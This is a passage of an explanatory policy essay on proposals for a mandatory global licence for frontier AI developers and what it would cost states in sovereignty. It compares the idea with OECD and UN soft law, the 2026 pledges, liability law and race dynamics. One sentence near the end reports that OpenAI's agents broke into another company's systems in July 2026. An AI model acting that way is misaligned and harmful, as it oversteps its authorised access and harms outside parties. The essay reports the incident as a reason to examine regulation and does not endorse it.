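# Mandatory global licensing of AI developers and its cost to state sovereignty

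## What is a mandatory global licence for AI developers, and who wants one?

A mandatory global licence for AI developers is a proposed permit that binding international law would require any company or state body to hold before building the most capable AI systems. The idea took shape in 2023, when technology executives, campaigners and legal scholars began to ask who should oversee systems that might escape human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction. As of October 2026, no such licence exists. The European Union and China have their own binding AI rules, and governments have signed several international declarations, but no treaty requires developers to get permission before training a model.

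### What a licence does

A licence is permission that someone must get from an authority before they can legally begin an activity. The authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, and later suspend or withdraw it.

EU financial law has a strict form of licensing. Huertas explains in an article on financial regulation that a firm must be fully authorised before it does any regulated business, and that where the rules don't address earlier activity, national regulators treat it as absolutely prohibited. Huertas thinks this is wasteful because a new firm's capital goes unused while it waits, and notes that other financial centres let applicants do a limited amount of business under supervision first. An AI regulator would also have to choose between making a developer wait for a full licence before training any model and letting it train smaller models while officials study its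 plans for the large one.

An authority that can refuse licences can also favour some applicants over others. In its general guidance on licensing, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, advises authorities to keep the process transparent, build in checks against abuse and give applicants an independent way to appeal.

People confuse several other instruments with licensing, but most of them lack this power to stop an activity in advance. Registration, for example, only requires a developer to tell the authority what it is doing. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recommended "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. That leaves a large question open, because under registration alone the authority could learn of a dangerous model but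 have no power to stop it.

Mandatory testing requires a developer to run certain tests or let the government run them, but the developer might still be allowed to release a model that does badly on them. If release also requires the government's approval, the testing rule is in effect a licence. In May 2026, Steve Bannon and 60 others called for such approval in a letter to President Trump, which asked that the government vet potentially dangerous frontier systems before allowing their release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*.

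An audit is an examination by outsiders, who report what they find. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to evaluate whether the model could carry out certain autonomous actions. OpenAI still decided for itself whether to release the model.

Under liability law, courts make a developer pay for harm after it happens. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, includes a proposal for punitive damages aimed at catastrophes that insurers could not cover. The threat of a ruinous judgment might well make developers careful, but it depends on the company being able to pay and on someone surviving to sue.

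Under a ban, developers have no licence to apply for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states postpone the development of AI far more capable than humans, potentially for decades, until people know how to make it safe. Even a developer with an excellent safety record would have to stop.

### Mandatory, global and aimed at developers

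"Mandatory" means that a developer cannot opt out. The United States currently has a looser, voluntary system. In June 2026, an executive order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to design a framework through which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The US government would preview qualifying models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Reddy reports that within a few weeks officials had used this system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That may be a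 fair account of the pressure on the companies, but on paper a developer can still decline, and only one country runs the framework.

A global licence would bind a developer wherever it is based, so a company refused a licence in one country could not avoid the refusal by moving to another. No state can create such a system alone. States would have to pool some of their sovereignty, meaning they would exercise a power jointly through a common body whose decisions bind each of them. That body might license developers itself or certify national regulators that do so. Either way, each government would give up some freedom to decide for itself, which scholars of international relations call a sovereignty cost.

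The licence would apply specifically to frontier developers, meaning organisations that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A hospital that uses an AI model to read scans would not need one, nor would a start-up that builds a travel app on somebody else's model. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, largely regulates how AI is used. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the Act as setting stricter rules for higher-risk applications and banning some uses outright, including social scoring.

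Proposals usually determine which developers need a licence by setting a threshold for what a model can do or for its training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A developer above the line might need two licences: a development licence to train a model, and a deployment licence to release the finished model or put it to use. An official deciding on a development licence has no model to test, and can judge only the developer's plans, security and record. By the deployment stage there is a model to examine, but if the worry is theft, or loss of control inside the laboratory, the damage may already have happened. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* therefore proposes scrutiny throughout training. Unlicensed training would be a crime, and developers would train larger models in steps,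 submitting saved intermediate versions to outside evaluators and logging them with a national regulator.

### Who has asked for one

The first prominent call came from industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, and that the agency should be able to revoke the licence. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) describes the proposal as one for a "U.S. or global agency". At the same hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Altman and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supported an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

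Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set the idea out in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources would eventually need to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could begin voluntarily and individual countries could follow. They mentioned licences only once, when explaining which smaller models should be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms" of that sort. An authority that can restrict deployment has much of the power of a licensing body, but they did not write that a developer must have the authority's approval before proceeding, which is the defining feature of a licence.

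Altman came closest to the full idea in his written testimony of June 2023, which told senators it would be important to consider "how to implement licensing regulations on a global scale". He offered no design, and the suggestion did not last. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his first appearance. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, which Khan (2026) examines in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is for a federal framework in the United States.

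Policy analysts had lost enthusiasm for a single world body even earlier. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. But by March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for one institution had faded because the problems were too varied and the geopolitics too difficult. It expected a patchwork of overlapping bodies that would rely at first on non-binding agreements.

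Campaign groups continued to argue for licensing, mostly at national level. In October 2023 Encode Justice, a youth movement, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, wrote to leading members of the US Congress in support of a tiered federal licence. The licence proposed in their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, would require developers to demonstrate before deployment that an advanced system is "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" and that its potential benefits outweigh its risks. It would cover high-risk uses of narrow AI as well as general-purpose models, so it would not apply only to frontier developers. The two groups also asked the United States to lead international talks on standards, with a view to binding agreements, but did not ask for a cross-border licence. The Future of Life Institute has since gone beyond licensing. Its September 2025 statement, which has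 some 134,000 signatories, calls for superintelligence to be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support for doing so.

The most detailed of these national schemes is ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. It has three licences:

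- A training licence, which is a development licence under another name, for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Applicants would submit plans for reducing risk, including how they would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous.
- A compute licence for cloud providers and data centres that run above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Holders would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
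- An application licence for anyone who builds on a licensed model, with automatic approval where the product adds no significant capability.

The second of these would cover many facilities too small to reach the training threshold alone in any practical time. A data centre exactly at the limit, running at full capacity, would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years. ControlAI presumably wants to license such facilities because a developer could combine several of them.

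ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence and use licences to govern whatever remains legal. Under its proposal, no developer could build a system that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. A regulator could revoke offenders' licences, delete their systems and pursue them under criminal law.

The brief also comes in national editions. For Britain, ControlAI would turn the AI Security Institute, an advisory body, into a statutory regulator. For the United States, it prefers an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce, led by commissioners from both parties and possibly funded by fees from the companies it regulates. Under ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, countries first legislate at home and then build pressure for an international treaty. After a pilot campaign of less than three months,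 the group counts more than 20 British parliamentarians as public supporters, over a third of those it briefed. ControlAI says they backed binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is a broader position than support for this licence.

Neal Fishman, a retired IBM engineer and author of technical books, has made the plainest demand for a global licence. In March 2026 he published a manifesto for a binding international accord on AI licences, modelled on the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization. According to his own press release, EIN Presswire's *Technology and AI Luminary Neal Fishman Publishes Manifesto* (2026), no company, government, university, non-profit or individual could create, train, deploy or materially modify an AI system without a licence. Fishman would make no exception for the military, arguing that exempting the most dangerous uses would undermine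 everything else. He would also hold named decision-makers personally liable, so that they could not shelter behind a company.

The scope of Fishman's proposal is unclear. His principle covers every AI system and everyone who makes one, which, read literally, includes a student who trains a small model for a class. But he would require registration only above a capability threshold, and he would adjust the obligations of open-source developers to the scale and context of deployment. Given these thresholds, the proposal looks more like a regime for powerful systems.

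Most international calls for AI regulation stop well short of a mandatory global licence. In 2025 some 200 experts, joined by former presidents and ministers, called for global "red lines" for AI. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they suggested starting with national drafts and verifiable scientific standards and eventually agreeing on a binding treaty, with no licence involved. Scholars have been more inventive, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a small literature of treaty designs, but these remain proposals.

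### Safe and ethical

Supporters of a licence have different reasons for wanting one. In this debate, "safe" usually refers to preventing catastrophe, so a developer should show that its system will not help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or escape human control. "Ethical" refers to fairness, rights and the effects on society, such as whether a system discriminates or spreads disinformation. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute asked for both and said that choosing between them was a false choice. Some harms raise both concerns. The two groups listed behavioural manipulation with bias and discrimination, but if a system is good enough at manipulating people, its makers could also be unable to control it.

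Other proposals cover only safety. ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities does not mention bias. Llerena's *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes a global regime built around safety measures and the accountability of the major actors, and deliberately leaves non-existential harms to other initiatives. The case for an international regime is simplest when it rests on safety. Llerena argues that if an uncontrollable AI would threaten all of humanity, every state has an interest in preventing it, no matter which state or company would build it first.

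That argument does not carry over easily to ethics. A single legislature can settle what counts as fair treatment for its own citizens, so a national licence can reasonably cover ethics as well, but states disagree deeply with one another. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts an American approach that defers to companies, a European one built around individual rights and a Chinese one built around state control, and notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI restrict content related to the "subversion of state power". OpenAI's founders wanted their international authority to let each country define what an AI may say. Fishman would instead make "ethical fitness" a condition of every licence, which would require governments to agree on a common test of ethics before anyone could apply.

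## What do the OECD and the UN do now?

Governments already cooperate on AI through the OECD and the United Nations, but almost entirely through soft law, meaning agreed international norms that create no legal duty, such as recommendations, principles and pledges. A frontier developer that ignored them all might lose some goodwill, but it could still train and release any model it liked unless a national law prohibited it.

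### The OECD's principles and company reports

The OECD's member governments adopted its main text on AI, a recommendation usually called the OECD AI Principles, in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. Under five of its principles, anyone who builds or runs AI should work for people's well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be open about how their systems work, keep them secure, and answer for the results. Five further recommendations, for governments alone, cover matters like research funding, workers' skills and international cooperation. In the 2024 revision, governments added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

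All the OECD's members have adopted its AI Principles, and so have several other countries, including Brazil. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group that includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's text. A government that adopts the OECD's Principles makes a political commitment. The OECD tracks national AI policies in a public database and reports on progress from time to time, but it has no procedure for penalising a government that does nothing.

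The OECD also runs a reporting scheme that deals more directly with frontier developers. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a code of conduct for organisations that build the most advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks begun by Japan. Developers who follow it test their models before and after release, partly with help from independent outsiders. They also protect the models from theft, share information about incidents and publish what their systems can and can't do. The code is voluntary, and leading companies agreed to report on it (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*).

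The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025. A company fills in a questionnaire about how it looks for risks, secures its models, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT, and a few very small firms, but Meta did not take part. The reports mostly describe procedures, such as paying people to attack a model and look for dangerous behaviour, and usually leave out how particular models performed. Each company decides how much to disclose, and the OECD doesn't inspect laboratories to check the answers.

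Political interest in the code has fluctuated. Shamir and Khullar complained that G7 leaders mostly left the governance of leading AI models off their agenda when they met in Canada in June 2025. The subject returned a year later, when political leaders and heads of AI companies held talks at the G7 summit in Évian, France.

A third OECD activity, the Global Partnership on AI, has even less to do with licensing, because it publishes research and advice and sets no rules for developers. Fifteen members, including the European Union, set it up in 2020 to bring experts together on practical projects. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's own AI work, and the combined partnership had 44 member countries.

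### The UN's resolutions, panel and dialogue

The UN's work is newer and includes far more countries. In March 2024 the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, adopted a resolution led by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July it adopted one led by China on helping poorer countries build and use AI. No state asked for a vote on either. The resolutions encourage governments to cooperate and develop safeguards, but they don't cover military AI and provide no way to check what governments or companies do.

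In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology. Secretary-General António Guterres has called it "the first universal agreement on AI governance", according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. It is universal because every member state had a say in it, but it is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. Its main practical result for AI was a commitment to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, which the Assembly set up in August 2025.

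The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from different regions and disciplines, UN India reports. They serve in a personal capacity, and their term began in February 2026. Guterres wanted the Panel to be the world's "early warning system and evidence engine". Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Both appeared with Guterres at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) on 1 July, when the Panel launched its preliminary report. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* quotes the Panel as warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", and that the technology is outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September.

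The Panel's work could matter a good deal to a future licensing body, which would need an agreed account of which capabilities are dangerous. But the General Assembly told the Panel to inform policy without prescribing it, which presumably means it can describe a danger but can't tell governments to license the developers responsible. The Panel also has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

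The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting place for governments, companies and civil society. Guterres set out three aims for it at its launch in September 2025: trustworthy AI, open innovation and compatible national rules. He also said it would complement the work of the OECD and the G7. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres told delegates that AI was spreading faster than anyone, including its makers, could keep up with.

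The Assembly designed the Geneva session to produce a co-chairs' summary of the discussion, not rules. The second session, planned for New York in 2027, is meant to seek nonbinding "common understandings" among governments.

The UN also helps countries build their own expertise. It supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and Guterres has proposed a global fund to pay for more such work, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). This matters for licensing because a country with nobody who can test a model would have to rely on others to judge whether a licence was deserved.

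### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026, at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to draw up within a year a shared framework for managing the risks of AI. He said it should be "globally inclusive and principles-based" and backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

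In his closing remarks at the summit, the UN chief made a less demanding request, asking states to "begin discussions" on a global AI safety framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This is compatible with his earlier request, but a government could satisfy it by attending talks without agreeing to a framework.

The content of the framework is also undecided. WAM reports that Guterres spoke of comparable risk assessments, common terminology, lessons from serious incidents and stronger national capacity to test AI, and that he did not assume a single approach for every country. According to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. Guterres didn't ask for a licensing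 system, but a testing regime could become the first stage of one if governments later barred developers from releasing models that fail. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to meet the deadline.

Some governments have gone further than Guterres on one point. On 22 September 2026, Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa, Turkey and 15 other countries said that UN members should "explore creating an international institution" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). This institution would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Verification means outsiders checking that a state or developer keeps its commitments. A licensing body would need all of these functions and also the power to refuse permission, which the 20 countries did not mention.

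### Why they work by soft law

The UN and the OECD use soft law for different legal reasons. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost any international problem, but it can only recommend how states should deal with it. The Security Council can bind every member state when it acts against a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision.

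The OECD's founding convention allows its member governments to make decisions that bind them, and they have done so in other fields, such as the testing of chemicals. For AI, they adopted a non-binding recommendation in 2019 instead. A binding decision would have been harder to agree on, because any member can block one by voting against it. It also would not have bound members that abstained, or China, which is not a member of the OECD.

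Even if mandatory licensing were legally possible, governments would have to want it. On the day that the 20 countries issued their statement, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in his speech to the General Assembly, Karadeglija reports. Few governments put it so strongly, but several that favour cooperation also want to decide for themselves. In November 2026, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

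Soft law suits such governments because they give up almost no sovereignty by agreeing to it. A minister can sign a declaration and later decide that it doesn't apply to a particular company. Governments can also change soft law quickly. The OECD's members revised the Principles in 2024 without asking any parliament to ratify the changes.

### What soft law achieves

Soft law can influence binding law. The clearest evidence is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which its members updated in November 2023. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty use very similar wording. Even governments that disagree about how to regulate AI increasingly agree on what an AI system is. A licensing treaty would need a shared definition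 like this to determine who must apply for a license.

The evidence on reporting habits is weaker. Before the Hiroshima scheme, no international body collected frontier developers' answers to the same set of questions. Now outsiders can compare what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tell the OECD about their risk management, and legislators who want to make reporting compulsory can start from the scheme's questionnaire. It is much harder to show that the scheme has made any developer more careful. The companies that volunteered for the first round may well have been those that already had respectable practices to report.

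Soft law can also lead to hard law, but only if parliaments write it into national legislation, as many have done with the minimum tax on multinational companies that governments negotiated through the OECD. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the content of the latest international declaration, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work", because voluntary standards hadn't worked before. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, similarly argued at Bridgetown that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power in AI.

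### A binding treaty without licences

One international agreement on AI does go beyond soft law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Signing only indicates an intention to be bound. The treaty binds states that ratify it, and only once five signatories have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members.

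States that become parties must make sure AI is used in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have risks assessed, give people a remedy when an AI system violates their rights, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They must also report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done.

The Convention does not require anyone to hold a licence, though a party could choose to meet its duties by licensing frontier developers. Its scope would make it a poor basis for a licensing requirement. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it mostly leaves out research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. A development licence would apply at that stage. Each state can also choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations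 directly to private companies or to deal with those companies by other means.

### Pledges in Washington and Paris

Governments and companies made two further sets of promises in late 2026, outside the OECD and the UN.

The first was the White House accord of 29 September, which Donald Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The companies promised to set up internal controls, use an external auditor and have a board committee oversee safety, the Associated Press and Forbes reported. No court can enforce these promises. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as focused mainly on self-regulation. That seems fair, since a company that hires its own auditor can presumably also replace it.

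The second was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which followed a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) takes its list of the first signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

- the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
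- four civil society organisations, namely LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

Some press reports do not clearly distinguish attending the meeting from signing the text. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). None of them is on this first list, although Global News counts Japan among the early endorsers. The text stayed open for signature, and two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were among those that had not signed at the launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear on both the Washington list and the first Paris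 list.

The Paris promises are more detailed than the Washington ones. ABC Color, drawing on a French presidential communiqué, reports that developers of advanced models undertook to:

- inform the public about the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems;
- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them;
- build in ways to shut the systems down;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

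Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. They also plan to provide secure channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories would work towards a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to loss of control and to malicious use in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They agreed to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository and to warn one another about serious incidents.

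The communiqué contains no timetable and no sanctions, according to Libnanews. Macron wants to change that, and argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to get access to markets. Governments that adopted this rule together would form a market-access club, which admits to its joint market only developers that meet common rules. The Paris promises would then be much closer to the conditions of a licence.

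### If a developer refuses outside testing

The table compares these instruments with a mandatory global licence. The last row describes a proposal, and the others describe existing texts or bodies.

| Instrument | Legal force | Addressee | Permission in advance | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Recommendation | Governments, and anyone who builds or runs AI | No | The OECD tracks national policies | None |
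| Hiroshima code and reporting | Voluntary | Developers of advanced AI | No | Companies report on themselves | None |
| Global Partnership on AI | Sets no rules | Governments and experts | No | None | None |
| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact | Recommendations and political commitments | Mainly governments | No | General reviews, no inspections | None |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | Advice and discussion | Mainly governments | No | The Panel assesses evidence, without access rights | None |
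| Council of Europe Convention | Binding on states that ratify, once in force | States | No | States report to the other parties | No fines from the treaty itself; remedies under national law |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | No | External auditors | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary | Governments, companies and civil society groups that signed | No | Outside evaluators, if the developer cooperates | None |
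| Mandatory global licence | Binding | Frontier developers | Yes | Tests and inspections | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal, plus penalties |

Suppose a frontier developer has trained a powerful model and plans to release it next month, but refuses to let any outsider test it first.

Critics could quote the OECD Principles as a standard but could not use them to stop the release. Somebody could complain to a national office set up under the OECD's separate guidelines for multinational companies, and the office could offer mediation, which the developer could decline. Under the Hiroshima scheme, the developer could write in its next report that it relies on its own testers, or it could send no report.

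The UN could do little about a single company. The Panel might write about the general danger of untested models, and delegates might raise the case at the next Dialogue. Guterres's framework might eventually include a testing regime, but so far he has only asked states to discuss one.

A government bound by the Council of Europe's treaty would have to make sure somebody assesses the risks to human rights, but it might accept the developer's own assessment. People whose rights the model violated after its release could seek a remedy in that country.

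The two pledges would put more pressure on companies that signed them. A Paris signatory would be breaking a specific promise about independent evaluation, and journalists and other signatories could say so. A signatory of the White House accord would face awkward questions if its auditor objected, though the company might argue that auditing its internal controls is different from testing a model. A developer that had signed neither text would not be breaking a promise.

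Under a mandatory licence, the refusal would stop the release, because the developer would need a deployment licence and the authority would turn down an application that lacked the required tests. Releasing the model anyway would be an offence. If the developer also held a development licence that required outside testing during training, the authority could suspend it.

The developer may have a decent reason to refuse, such as a fear that an evaluator would leak its trade secrets or that thieves could steal the model while it was outside the company's network. Today it can refuse without convincing anyone. Under a licence, it would have to persuade the authority to accept a different evaluator or a more secure way to run the tests, and it could appeal if the authority was unreasonable.

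The developer's home government would also lose some freedom. At present, it can allow a release because it trusts the company or wants the model on the market before a foreign rival's. Binding international rules would require it to stop the release until the tests were done.

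## Why make a licence mandatory and global?

Supporters of a mandatory global licence have to explain why a government should give up the freedom to let its own developers go ahead. Their argument has three steps. First, some harms are too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards, so developers must get an authority's permission before they act. Second, companies and states that limit themselves voluntarily fall behind those that don't, so the limits must be compulsory. Third, national licences leave gaps because harm crosses borders and developers can move. Someone could accept the first two steps and still think national law is enough.

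### Harm that nobody can pay for

When a chemical plant explodes, its victims can usually claim on insurance, bonds or a compensation fund. An essay published by Common Dreams, an American news site, points out that these tools all assume money can make up for the harm. The essay argues that money could not make up for a catastrophe of the kind AI companies themselves warn about, so only rules applied beforehand would be effective, including licensing and a legal power to halt dangerous work.

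The problem arises even with harms far smaller than human extinction. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that cannot pay in full what they legally owe for an accident. For example, a developer worth $100 billion might plan a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage (the numbers are invented). The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $3 billion on a precaution that would remove the danger, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

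Insurance could close some of this gap if insurers sold enough of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI accidents seen so far, but treats catastrophic risks as "another story". *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a model based on nuclear power, in which frontier developers would be liable for critical accidents regardless of fault, up to a cap that would let insurers cover them. In practice, developers' solvency already limits what they pay, so the cap is a smaller concession than it sounds.

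None of this makes licensing better than liability in general. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier developers might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims might struggle to trace the harm to a particular model. Both problems favour rules set in advance. But developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally best, because regulators misjudge risks and injurers sometimes escape paying.

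Supporters of licensing also tend to overlook that an official might license a dangerous model in good faith. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that some harms appear only once people use a system, and that nobody can reliably estimate their probability. The argument from irreparable harm supports adding a licence to liability law, but does not justify dropping liability.

### Why holding back alone is costly

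In an open letter on 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called self-regulation by frontier developers "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He welcomed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to pace its progress, but said that governments also had to regulate. He wrote that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept.

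Competition is one reason to doubt self-regulation. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, the engineering professor Fauchet (2026) writes that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them," and thinks the same is true of countries.

People inside the industry seem to agree. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that 1,134 employees of rival developers signed an open letter the next month asking for tools to slow automated AI development. These insiders know the business, but they have their own interests. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, worries that large companies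 will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

A simple game shows how two sensible states could end up in a race that neither wants. Each state decides whether to bind its developers to strict limits. The payoffs are invented, and each state prefers a higher number for itself.

| | B binds its developers | B does not |
|---|---|---|
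| A binds its developers | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A does not | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B binds, A gets 3 by binding and 4 by staying free. If B stays free, A gets 0 by binding and 1 by staying free. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by staying free, and B is in the same position. So neither binds and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had bound.

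Now suppose a state that stays out while the other binds its developers is penalised, perhaps by losing access to the other's market. With a penalty of 2, staying out is worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by joining. Any penalty above 1 has the same effect, so once both states have bound their developers, neither gains by leaving.

The penalty may not be enough to get the two states to join. If only members punish outsiders, there is no penalty while both states are out, and the first state to bind itself would drop from 1 to 0. The states could avoid this with a treaty that takes effect only after both have ratified it, because the first to ratify would give up nothing while it waited.

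Real states also deal with each other year after year. If one state's cheating ends the agreement for good, the cheating state gains one point in the first year and then loses two in every later year. That might deter cheating without a formal penalty, but only if the other state finds out quickly and a year's lead isn't enough to win the race.

All of this assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a free race. A state that expects to win, or that thinks the danger is slight, might value the free race at 4 and restraint at 3, which would give it no reason to set up the regime. Common Dreams quotes President Trump, after his September summit with Xi Jinping, explaining why he would not cooperate on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

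Companies will also do more without being forced than the argument assumes. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the cost as significant. The game predicts that such voluntary restraint won't last once a rival pulls ahead, and a pause of some weeks is too short to test that.

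### The gaps between national licences

A national licence protects people only from accidents in their own country's laboratories. Tran argues that no single state could regulate or repair the consequences of a catastrophic AI failure. Smaller harms cross borders too. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model that anyone can download. If the chatbot gives false health advice, local courts can probably deal with the company, but the American developer's legal responsibility is unsettled.

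Suppose five jurisdictions each host the same amount of frontier development, and each has a 2% chance per year of a serious accident, independent of the others. Licensing cuts that chance to 0.1%. These figures are also invented.

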